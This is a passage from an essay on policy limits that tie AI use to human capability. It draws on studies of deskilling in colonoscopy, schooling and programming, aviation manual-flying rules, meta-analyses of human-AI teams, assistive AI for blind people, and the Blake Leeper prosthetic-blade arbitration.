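This repair also fails for emergency braking, because no one can check the decision to brake before the car has either stopped or hit the child. Braking for no reason can also be dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, mentions 18 complaints about trucks that braked with nothing in front of them, and some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the lane. Under the 2024 rule, carmakers will have to certify that their vehicles can pass track tests for both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily.

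Biologists do much the same with protein predictions. Confirming a predicted shape in the laboratory can take about as long as finding the shape there without AI, so the predictions would save little time if biologists checked every one. Instead, they compare a sample of predictions with structures that laboratories have found but not yet published, and use the results to decide how much to trust the rest.

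If a lawmaker let a good test record count as a check, AlphaFold and emergency brakes would both pass. The rule would then depend on how often a system is right, regardless of what people can do. That may well be a better rule, but it sets a minimum standard, like the one for driverless cars, rather than a limit on capability.

Requiring that people be able to check AI's work also forbids some tasks that the original rule allowed, such as writing large programs and long-range forecasts, which people do for a living. A lawmaker could allow these tasks again by permitting AI to do anything that people can either do or check. But AI could then write the bank's million lines of code, because programmers could have written them, even if nobody could find the line that lets an attacker in.

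## Would the limit keep people from becoming dependent on AI?

A human-capability limit would let AI write a bank's software even if the bank no longer employed anyone who could. A bank that dismissed its programmers years ago, or kept them on to approve code they no longer read, would depend completely on AI without breaking the rule.

The rule stated in the second section is met as long as one programmer in the country has the skill, even if everyone else has lost it. To prevent dependence, a regulator would have to find out whether the people who rely on the AI could carry on without it.

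How much this matters depends on whether people lose skills when AI does their work. Researchers have started to measure this in hospitals, schools and software development, and their results conflict.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI can check the video for polyps, some of which turn into cancer, and mark possible ones. Doctors have long found polyps by eye, so a human-capability limit would allow this use of AI.

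In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the results. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier in about six of every hundred patients they examined without AI.

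The patients may have differed, since nobody assigned them at random. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. With so few colonoscopies, the true drop could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A larger study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The six experienced doctors found one in about 27–28% of patients throughout.

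The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish figures would be a guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figures to the situation some months later.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Trainees also normally improve over two years, which could hide some deskilling. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

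Doctors might even learn from the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

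### Learning with the answers to hand

People who are still learning have no earlier skill to fall back on. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 1,000 high school pupils in mathematics. The trial consisted of four 90-minute sessions at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group used a tutoring version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton explains.

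Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version largely avoided this loss. A human-capability limit would treat the two versions alike, because a maths teacher can do everything either of them did.

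Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Entrance exam scores fell by 24% for high school and 18% for college, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

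About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly and so well that they had probably let AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

These pupils decided when to start using AI and later reported the date in a survey. Strömberg and colleagues compare how each group's scores changed, which removes the effect of lasting differences between pupils. The comparison doesn't account for pupils who lost interest in school at the same time as they took up AI, and their falling scores would make AI look worse than it is. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

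Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. That half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

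The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to fix on their own, while the AI group had run into a median of one. People need to be able to find errors to check AI-written code, so losing that skill would weaken a rule that relied on people checking AI's work.

The seven people in the AI group who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI, so keener programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment took about an hour, and no participant needed the library for their job.

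Some of the measured harm comes from how researchers select participants. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had people practise fractions with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the test problems and the unaided group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not from the AI group, where the assistant had supplied the answers. When they repeated the experiment with 585 people selected by a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

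In that second experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. The practice lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so part of the effect may be a brief loss of momentum.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI helped people learn. 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. However, each test had only a handful of multiple-choice questions, and learning facts about gene editing is different from practising a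 skill such as algebra.

Across these studies, people who asked AI for explanations generally kept or gained ability, while those who asked for finished answers generally lost some. A human-capability limit does not distinguish between these uses, because it depends only on which task the AI does.

### When the baseline moves

If people lose skills, a limit based on present human ability gets stricter. Suppose a law allows AI to do a job as long as at least half the members of the profession could do it unaided. The profession has 1,000 members, and all of them can. Each year 25 of them retire and 25 newcomers replace them, but only 10 of the newcomers can do the job unaided, because they trained with AI. After 33 years, 505 members can still do the job unaided. A year later only 490 can, so the law no longer allows AI to do it.

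In this example, the law would take the AI away when 510 of the 1,000 members couldn't work without it and only 150 of the original members were left to teach them, even though nobody had forgotten anything.

The same thing could happen much faster if the law set a minimum standard for unaided human work. Suppose it allowed AI in colonoscopy only where doctors could find adenomas in at least 25% of patients without it. The Polish doctors would have met that standard before the AI arrived and failed it within a few months. They would then have had to work without AI when their unaided detection was at its worst. If the loss is temporary, as the Norwegian results suggest, they would recover, get the AI back and perhaps lose the skill again.

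This tightening has some value as a warning, and a defender of the limit might welcome it because it would ban the AI before everyone in a profession became dependent. But a ban is a poor response. A regulator who learned that only 60% of a profession could work unaided could instead require more training while plenty of people could still provide it.

The regulator would also need to notice the decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show much more about how people apply skills they already have than about whether they are gaining new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. An AI company might know that a million accountants used its product last month without knowing how many could have done the work themselves.

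Lawmakers could instead fix the baseline at what people could do in, say, 2025. That would keep the AI legal and avoid a sudden ban, but the limit would no longer depend on whether people can still do the work. A fixed date suits OpenAI's measurements of uplift, which track what AI adds, but preventing dependence requires tracking the abilities people lose.

A third option is to count people as able to do a task if they could relearn it within a set number of hours. This would avoid banning AI from a task when a short course could restore people's skills. But relearning requires teachers, equipment and real cases to practise on, all of which become scarce when a profession stops doing the work. A 200-hour course that existed only on paper would satisfy the law without enabling anyone to relearn the skill.

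An AI company would have some reason to keep its users skilled if its product became illegal when they lost their skills. It could offer hints before answers, as the Turkish tutor did. However, users' skills depend on every product they use, so if one company made its product less convenient to keep them skilled, most of the benefit would go to other companies. It would also probably lose customers to a rival that just gave them the answer.

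### Using AI only for what one already does well

A baseline set relative to the user, such as Willingham's principle for students, addresses dependence more directly because it applies to the person who relies on the AI.

Willingham argues that teachers assign essays because students learn from the thinking involved, not because anyone needs the essays. Several large American school districts let students use AI to brainstorm, and Los Angeles also lets older students use it to edit their text. Willingham objects that students learn from brainstorming and editing too. He would let an engineering student use a calculator for long multiplication, which she mastered years ago, but would not let an algebra student use software that does the algebra.

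One objection is that AI can support learning by criticising a student's attempts. Willingham doubts that this works for beginners studying alone. They don't know enough to ask good questions, so they tend to accept whatever the AI suggests. They would also have to choose the harder way of using it every time, and he thinks that is a lot to expect of anyone. He makes an exception for software designed for teaching.

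The evidence supports him fairly well. The tutoring version in Turkey, which largely avoided the loss, is the kind of product he exempts. In China, where pupils picked their own tools and worked unsupervised, most users seem to have let AI do their homework. The American undergraduates are a counterexample, since they learned unfamiliar material with an ordinary chatbot and would have learned somewhat less under his principle. But they were supervised and paid according to how well they did, so they may not be typical of a teenager at home with an essay due the next day.

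Another objection is that competent students still need practice. A ninth-grader who can write a decent paragraph would get worse, or at least stop improving, if AI wrote all their paragraphs from then on. This is why Willingham added the word "well". He leaves it to teachers to judge whether a task is still part of what the student should be learning.

He does not extend the principle to the workplace, where the product matters. That makes sense when an employer needs a report by Friday, but people learn much of their profession at work. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were adults doing the sort of task a new job involves, and those who had access to AI learned less.

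Even at work, the principle would not have protected the Polish doctors. They were experienced and already good at finding adenomas, so they would have qualified to use AI from the first day. The principle helps people acquire a skill before they hand the task to AI, but it doesn't help them keep the skill afterwards. To do that, it would have to retest people periodically and withdraw the AI from those who failed, except those who need it because of a disability, whom the next section covers.

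The limit would be hard to enforce without supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment service and watched recordings of participants' screens. A school can hold exams in a room without computers, but hardly anyone would accept having their screen monitored at home.

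Schneier, who credits his distinction between work and the gym to Daniel Miessler, says he explains it in every class and his students use AI anyway. They are short of time and fear looking bad next to classmates who use it. A student who writes her own essay may get a lower grade this term, and nobody will notice the ability she gains for years. If everyone in the class had to stop using AI, she would no longer be at a disadvantage, which is a reason for a school to make a rule instead of leaving the choice to students.

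His distinction is also hard to apply to a task that is both. When a junior lawyer drafts a contract, the client needs the contract and the lawyer needs the practice. The firm earns money from the contract straight away, but if the lawyer leaves, another firm may get the benefit of the practice. If firms could choose, many would call the task work. But clients in 2040 will want senior lawyers who can judge whether a contract drafted by AI is good.

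### Delegating only what one can do

Lightcone Infrastructure, a small Californian nonprofit, has a rule that its staff should not delegate a task they don't know how to do themselves, unless they really have to or the task is highly specialised. The rule covers both automating work and handing it to other people.

Lightcone's main reason is control. Someone who has never done a task can't tell good work from bad, and may set the standard too low or impossibly high. If the task later holds up a whole project, they can't step in to help. The people they delegate to may also build systems that nobody else understands, then defend those systems to protect their own jobs. A company that depends on AI-written software could run into all of these problems.

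The standard is much lower than Willingham's. A manager only has to be able to do the task slowly or clumsily, and can then hand it to someone ten times better. If a toilet is blocked, a member of staff should call a plumber, ask how to fix it and do the repair while the plumber watches. Next time they can leave it to the plumber, knowing roughly how long it takes and what a good job looks like.

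Critics object that the rule can't scale. The chief executive of a company of thousands would have to learn something about every job in it, and people shouldn't have to understand fertiliser production in order to eat. Lightcone replies that the rule may well not scale, and that it was not choosing principles for an organisation of hundreds. Some supporters think larger firms could adapt the rule by having each manager learn only the work one level below, or by treating "hiring and supervising lawyers" as a skill in itself. But the second change would let a manager judge lawyers' work without being able to do it, so the rule would become one about checking work rather than doing it.

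The objection is much stronger for a whole society. If a person relies on AI for 200 kinds of task and needs 20 hours to learn the basics of each, learning them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Practicing each skill for two hours a year to maintain it would take another ten working weeks every year. People already depend on each other for most things. It would be odd to forbid someone to get medical information from an AI because they couldn't have worked it out alone, when they could ask a doctor the same question.

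Dependence on AI differs from dependence on a doctor mainly in how it fails. Doctors fall ill or retire one at a time, while a single software fault could stop an AI system everywhere at once. For most tasks, it would be enough if some people nearby could take over. A hospital, for example, needs a few doctors who can perform colonoscopies without the AI.

### Pilots who still fly by hand

Airline pilots have for decades had to remain able to take over from the autopilot. The best-known example of why is the crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended that pilots regularly practice flying manually, including at high altitude.

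US rules now require airline pilots to practise manual flying in a simulator, including recovery from a stall, which the Air France crew failed to achieve. Pilots must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, although those made in a simulator can count. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on normal flights when conditions are suitable. It warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce pilots' skills.

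These measures don't limit what the autopilot may do. Regulators maintain the human baseline directly, so airlines can use a better autopilot even if pilots haven't improved. If the limit instead moved with human ability, a decline in pilots' skills could suddenly make the autopilot illegal. Under these measures, a pilot who falls out of practice has to retrain before flying again, but the autopilot stays in use.

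Practicing manual flying costs money. If an airline gave each of 5,000 pilots eight extra hours a year in a simulator, two at a time, at $500 an hour, it would spend $10 million on 20,000 simulator hours, before paying the pilots for their time. Practice on real flights is cheaper but adds to the workload of the other pilot, who has to watch more closely. It is also mostly limited to the climb and descent, because planes at cruising altitude fly close enough together that the rules call for automatic altitude control.

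Some hospital patients would be worse off if doctors worked without AI to stay in practice. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 7.6 percentage points more of their patients with AI than before they had it. If they worked without it on one patient in five, they would miss polyps in about 15 more patients per thousand. The experienced doctors would miss no more than they do now, since AI hadn't helped them. A hospital could reduce the harm by having a doctor examine the bowel first unaided and then again with AI, although this would take longer.

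People also have to practise the right skill. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, an accountant who practised only the arithmetic might forget how to spot accounts that make no sense.

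A practice rule is easier to apply in aviation than in most work because pilots are few, need licences, and already record their hours. Nobody could require every tenant to write a letter without AI every 90 days, and the harm from losing that skill would rarely justify such a rule. A practice rule makes most sense where an AI failure could kill people before anyone had time to retrain, as in hospitals and power grids.

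Practice can't prevent dependence on AI for work that people were never able to do, because they have no skill to maintain. Engineers already face this problem with aircraft such as the F-16 fighter, which is too unstable for a pilot to fly without its flight-control system. They built that system with four parallel channels so that the plane can keep flying if one fails.

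## What would the limit mean for people who use AI to extend their abilities?

Engineers put a computer in the F-16 because no pilot could fly it without one. Some people have long hoped that computers would extend thinking in the same way. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, published a plan for "augmenting" the human intellect. He wanted people to solve problems faster and better, and to solve some that had seemed insoluble. A human-capability limit would forbid that last aim if the baseline is what people can do unaided, but would place almost no restriction on it if the baseline is what they can do with tools.

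### A baseline that rises with every tool

Suppose a law lets a new AI tool do any job that a person could finish in 40 hours with the tools already on sale, and each new tool halves the time a job takes. The first tool is allowed to do jobs that take an unaided person 40 hours. With it, a person can finish an 80-hour job in 40 hours, so the second tool is allowed to do 80-hour jobs. The tenth is allowed to do jobs that would take an unaided person 20,480 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The law stops only a company that tries to release a tool before the earlier ones that would make it legal.

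That might be useful, since gradual progress gives regulators time to study each tool. But a company with a powerful model could avoid the delay by first releasing a series of weaker versions a week apart. An aided baseline also favours whatever is already on the market. Anyone with AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, so the law would allow a rival to AlphaFold but forbid a system whose abilities were as new as AlphaFold's once were.

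An unaided baseline doesn't rise like this, but it forbids much of what Engelbart wanted. Suppose a patient takes 12 medicines. A doctor could look up all 66 possible pairs in a reference book, but such books contain little about the 220 possible groups of three. If AI could predict which of those groups were dangerous, the doctor would prescribe more safely than any doctor could alone, so an unaided baseline would forbid the prediction.

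A legislature could try to avoid both problems by freezing the list of tools, so that AI may do whatever people could do with the tools of 2020. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline only measures change since then, but a permission rule with a fixed date would hold people in 2040 to what they could have done 20 years earlier. The exact date would also matter a lot. DeepMind released the accurate version of AlphaFold in July 2021, so a list frozen at the end of 2020 would forbid its predictions and one frozen a year later would allow them.

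New knowledge would complicate the rule even with a fixed list of tools. If mathematicians publish a shortcut in 2030 that cuts a year of calculation to a day, anyone can use it with pencil and paper. The law would have to specify whether its baseline human from 2020 knows the shortcut. If so, the baseline rises with every discovery, including those people make with AI. If not, the law forbids AI from doing something any student can do.

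### How much do people gain by working with AI?

How much people would lose under an unaided baseline depends partly on how far AI takes them beyond what they can do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of five points.

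People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

A person and an AI system working together can easily do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI alone gives the right answer 90 times and the person alone gives it 70 times. If the person, working with the AI, corrects three of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules eight of its right answers, the team gets 85 cases right.

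The average combines two very different results. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) report in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* that teams outperformed either the person or the AI alone in experiments where people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Presumably someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

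Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in a later and almost entirely separate set of experiments, all on generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, teams did worse than the better member by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. There had been some reason to think the losses were an early problem, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022–23.

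AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differed greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The participants may not have had much chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the experiments in the 2024 analysis, which they group into 74 studies. People typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback to any participants. Teams that got feedback did slightly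 better than their better member alone (0.12), and teams that didn't did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than their better member (−0.31), while teams with both may have done better (0.30, from only 24 results). No study tested feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, so other features of the experiments could explain the gap. Still, people who work with the same system for years and see how its answers turn out might do better than these averages suggest.

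These experiments needed people to attempt every task without AI for comparison. A limit on kinds of task would therefore permit practically all of this work, and only a limit on performance would affect it. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, while the other 30% do at least as well unaided. A performance limit based on what people in general can do would allow this improvement, but a user-relative baseline would forbid it because the average person could not do as well alone.

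### Describing a photograph to someone who can't see it

A user-relative baseline would harm disabled people the most. A blind woman can use AI on her phone to read the label on a tin or describe a photograph of her grandchildren. Because she couldn't do either herself, the baseline would forbid both uses, but it would allow them for her sighted neighbour, who has little need for them.

A baseline set by people in general would allow her to use the app, because almost any sighted adult can read a label. Before AI could do this well, blind people could get the same help from sighted volunteers on video calls through an app called Be My Eyes. The AI takes over a job that people were doing, which is what the limit is supposed to allow.

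The general baseline works less well when a machine achieves an ordinary result by a method no person could use. Researchers have implanted electrodes in the brains of people who can no longer speak and used AI to turn the signals into words. Nearly everyone can speak, but the limit would still leave these patients silent if it defined the task as reading words from brain signals, which nobody can do. The law would have to define assistive tasks by their result for the user.

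Lawmakers who preferred a user-relative baseline could exempt disabled people from it, but they would then need a test for disability. American law generally counts people as blind if, even with glasses, their better eye sees at 20 feet only what a normal eye sees at 200. Under that definition, someone with slightly better sight would lose the app. So would a man who never learned to read, unless the law counted illiteracy as a disability. People who did qualify would have to prove their disability to a software company.

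The law would also have to say how much help the exemption allows. An app that describes a bird as "small and brown" gives a blind user roughly what most sighted people would notice. If it names the species, it tells her more than most of them could work out themselves. A lawmaker might want to let AI help her do only what she could have done if she could see.

### Blake Leeper's running blades

Sports officials have tried a rule of this kind. Blake Leeper, an American sprinter and double amputee, runs on carbon-fibre blades. In 2018 he ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds, about half a second faster than the Olympic qualifying time. World Athletics, which governs the sport, banned mechanical aids unless the athlete could show that the aid gave him no "overall competitive advantage over an athlete not using such aid". It decided that Leeper had not shown this, and he appealed.

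In *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations*, three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport first had to decide which athlete the rule referred to. They considered several possibilities, each resembling a possible baseline for AI.

| Compare Leeper on his blades with | Effect of the rule | Similar baseline for AI |
|---|---|---|
| the best 400-metre runner in the world | anyone slower than the champion may use any aid | best living expert |
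| Leeper without blades | no amputee may use blades | what the user can do unaided |
| some other able-bodied runner | depends on which runner | typical adult or trained professional |
| Leeper as he would have run with biological legs | blades may make up for his disability but do no more | what the user could do without the disability |

The arbitrators called the first two "illogical, arbitrary and absurd" and saw no principled way to choose another runner, so they compared Leeper with himself as he would be with biological legs. They also held that World Athletics had to prove the advantage existed, rather than make disabled athletes disprove it, because many could not afford the scientific tests. They gave Leeper the benefit of any real doubt.

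Nobody could time Leeper running on biological legs, so both sides had to estimate how fast he would have been. His experts calculated that the blades added 1.81 seconds to his 400-metre time, mainly by slowing his start. By that estimate, he would have run his best race in 42.57 seconds with biological legs, almost half a second under the world record. The arbitrators doubted that he would have been the fastest sprinter in history, and concluded that the blades must also help him in some way.

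World Athletics' experts said Leeper's blades made him too tall. He stood 189.2 centimetres on them, about 15 more than Paralympic rules would have allowed. The experts estimated that lowering him by 15 centimetres would add about eight seconds to his time. The arbitrators accepted that the extra height saved him several seconds and barred him from using those blades at the Olympics and the World Athletics Series.

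The University of Colorado Boulder reports that scientists who had tested Leeper disagreed. They had found that runners on taller blades take longer steps but move their legs more slowly, so their top speed stays the same. The arbitrators gave this little weight because the study had only five runners, too few to show that height makes no difference.

### How tall would he have been?

The Paralympic formula estimates an athlete's natural height from the parts of the body that remain. An official measures sitting height, thigh, upper arm and forearm, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results. The athlete's limit is this estimate plus 1.91 centimetres, to allow for normal variation between people. Leeper's limit was 174.44 centimetres, so his estimated natural height must have been about 172.5.

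If 1.91 centimetres is the standard deviation of the formula's errors, about one athlete in six would naturally have been taller than the limit. An amputee who would have had unusually long legs may not race on prostheses of that length, although able-bodied runners with such legs are allowed to compete.

In December 2020 Leeper applied to run on shorter blades that made him 185.42 centimetres tall, still 11 centimetres over the limit. World Athletics refused in April 2021, and he appealed again. This time his lawyers at Winston & Strawn mainly argued that the data behind the formula covered only white and Asian people, whereas Leeper is Black. The formula came from a 2009 study of white athletes, and researchers had since checked it on small groups in Australia and Japan. Black people have, on average, longer limbs and shorter trunks for their height, so a formula based on white bodies could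 underestimate how tall a Black athlete would have been.

World Athletics (2020) had already rejected the charge of racism, saying that the formula used the best available evidence and had applied to all Paralympic athletes for years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) dismissed Leeper's second appeal that June. The panel found no evidence that the formula misjudged Black athletes, and did not accept the argument that a lack of testing on them made it unsound. Experts on both sides agreed that such a test would be desirable, and the panel strongly encouraged World Athletics to carry one out.

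Measurements of American soldiers now support part of the complaint. The Paralympic rules have six formulas for each sex, for athletes with different limbs missing, and most are less accurate for Black Americans than for white Americans, usually underestimating their height. The formula for men with intact thighs and arms, like Leeper, is much more accurate. It underestimates Black men's height by only about half a centimetre on average, although it can be wrong by four or five centimetres for an individual. An error of that size would not have made up for the 11 centimetres, so Leeper would probably have lost even with better data, but an athlete two centimetres over the limit might have won.

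Leeper could still race on the shorter blades at other international meetings, but World Athletics would list his results separately and not recognise them, according to its *Court of Arbitration decision on second appeal from Blake Leeper* (2021).

A similar limit on AI would be much harder to calculate. Height is a single number, and the rest of an athlete's body gives a fair idea of how tall they would have been. Nothing comparable would show how well a woman blind from birth would recognise birds if she could see. Each application to World Athletics also covered only one athlete and one pair of blades. Leeper's first application took more than seven months, and AI companies often update their products in less time than that.

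There is also less reason for such a limit outside sport. Another runner loses a place in the final if Leeper's blades make him unnaturally fast, but nobody loses anything when an app names birds for a blind woman. Exams and job applications are more like races, and examiners and employers can make their own rules about AI.

### Treatment and enhancement

Sport applies a similar test to medicines. An athlete may take a banned drug for an illness if the drug is very unlikely to improve performance beyond what a return to a "normal state of health" would. Doctors and health insurers similarly distinguish treatment, which restores normal health, from enhancement, which goes further.

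The philosopher Norman Daniels gave the best-known defence of this boundary, beginning with *Just Health Care* (1985). He counts as disease whatever makes a person's body or mind work less well than is typical for the species. Disease matters to justice because it cuts people off from careers and ways of life that their talents would otherwise open to them. Society therefore owes people treatment that restores normal functioning, but does not generally owe them improvements beyond it. On this view, the blind woman has a claim to an app that reads labels, but a sighted birdwatcher has no such claim to one that identifies birds.

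Daniels describes two short boys, Johnny and Billy, who are both expected to grow to about 160 centimetres. Johnny is short because a brain tumour has left him without enough growth hormone, and Billy because his parents are very short. Both will face the same disadvantages, and the same injections might help both, but only Johnny has a disease. Daniels admits that distinguishing between them on this basis can look arbitrary. He defends the distinction because people can agree on it and apply it publicly, and because without it society might have to correct every trait that puts someone at a disadvantage.

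Critics say that the line often falls in the wrong place. John Harris points out in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that vaccines give people an immunity they would not normally have, and hardly anyone thinks they are less worthwhile for that. He would ask only whether a change does a person good. Daniels can reply that vaccines protect normal functioning by preventing disease. But by that reasoning, a treatment may give people an abnormal ability as long as it serves a normal purpose, and much AI would qualify, including the doctor's warning about 220 groups of medicines.

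In "Against Normal Function" (2000), Ron Amundson distinguishes how well people do something from how they do it. A wheelchair user may get around town as quickly as someone on foot, though in an unusual way. Experienced blind computer users often listen to text at several times the speed of ordinary speech. If an exemption let AI give a blind woman only what a sighted person would see, she might have to listen to a 300-page report from the beginning when she would rather ask which pages mention her street.

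Daniels may be right about where the line falls, but he uses it to decide what society should help people pay for. He doesn't argue that enhancement is wrong, and the birdwatcher remains free to buy the app with his own money. A legislature could follow Daniels in deciding who gets assistive AI at public expense, but it would need another argument to take the app away from the birdwatcher.
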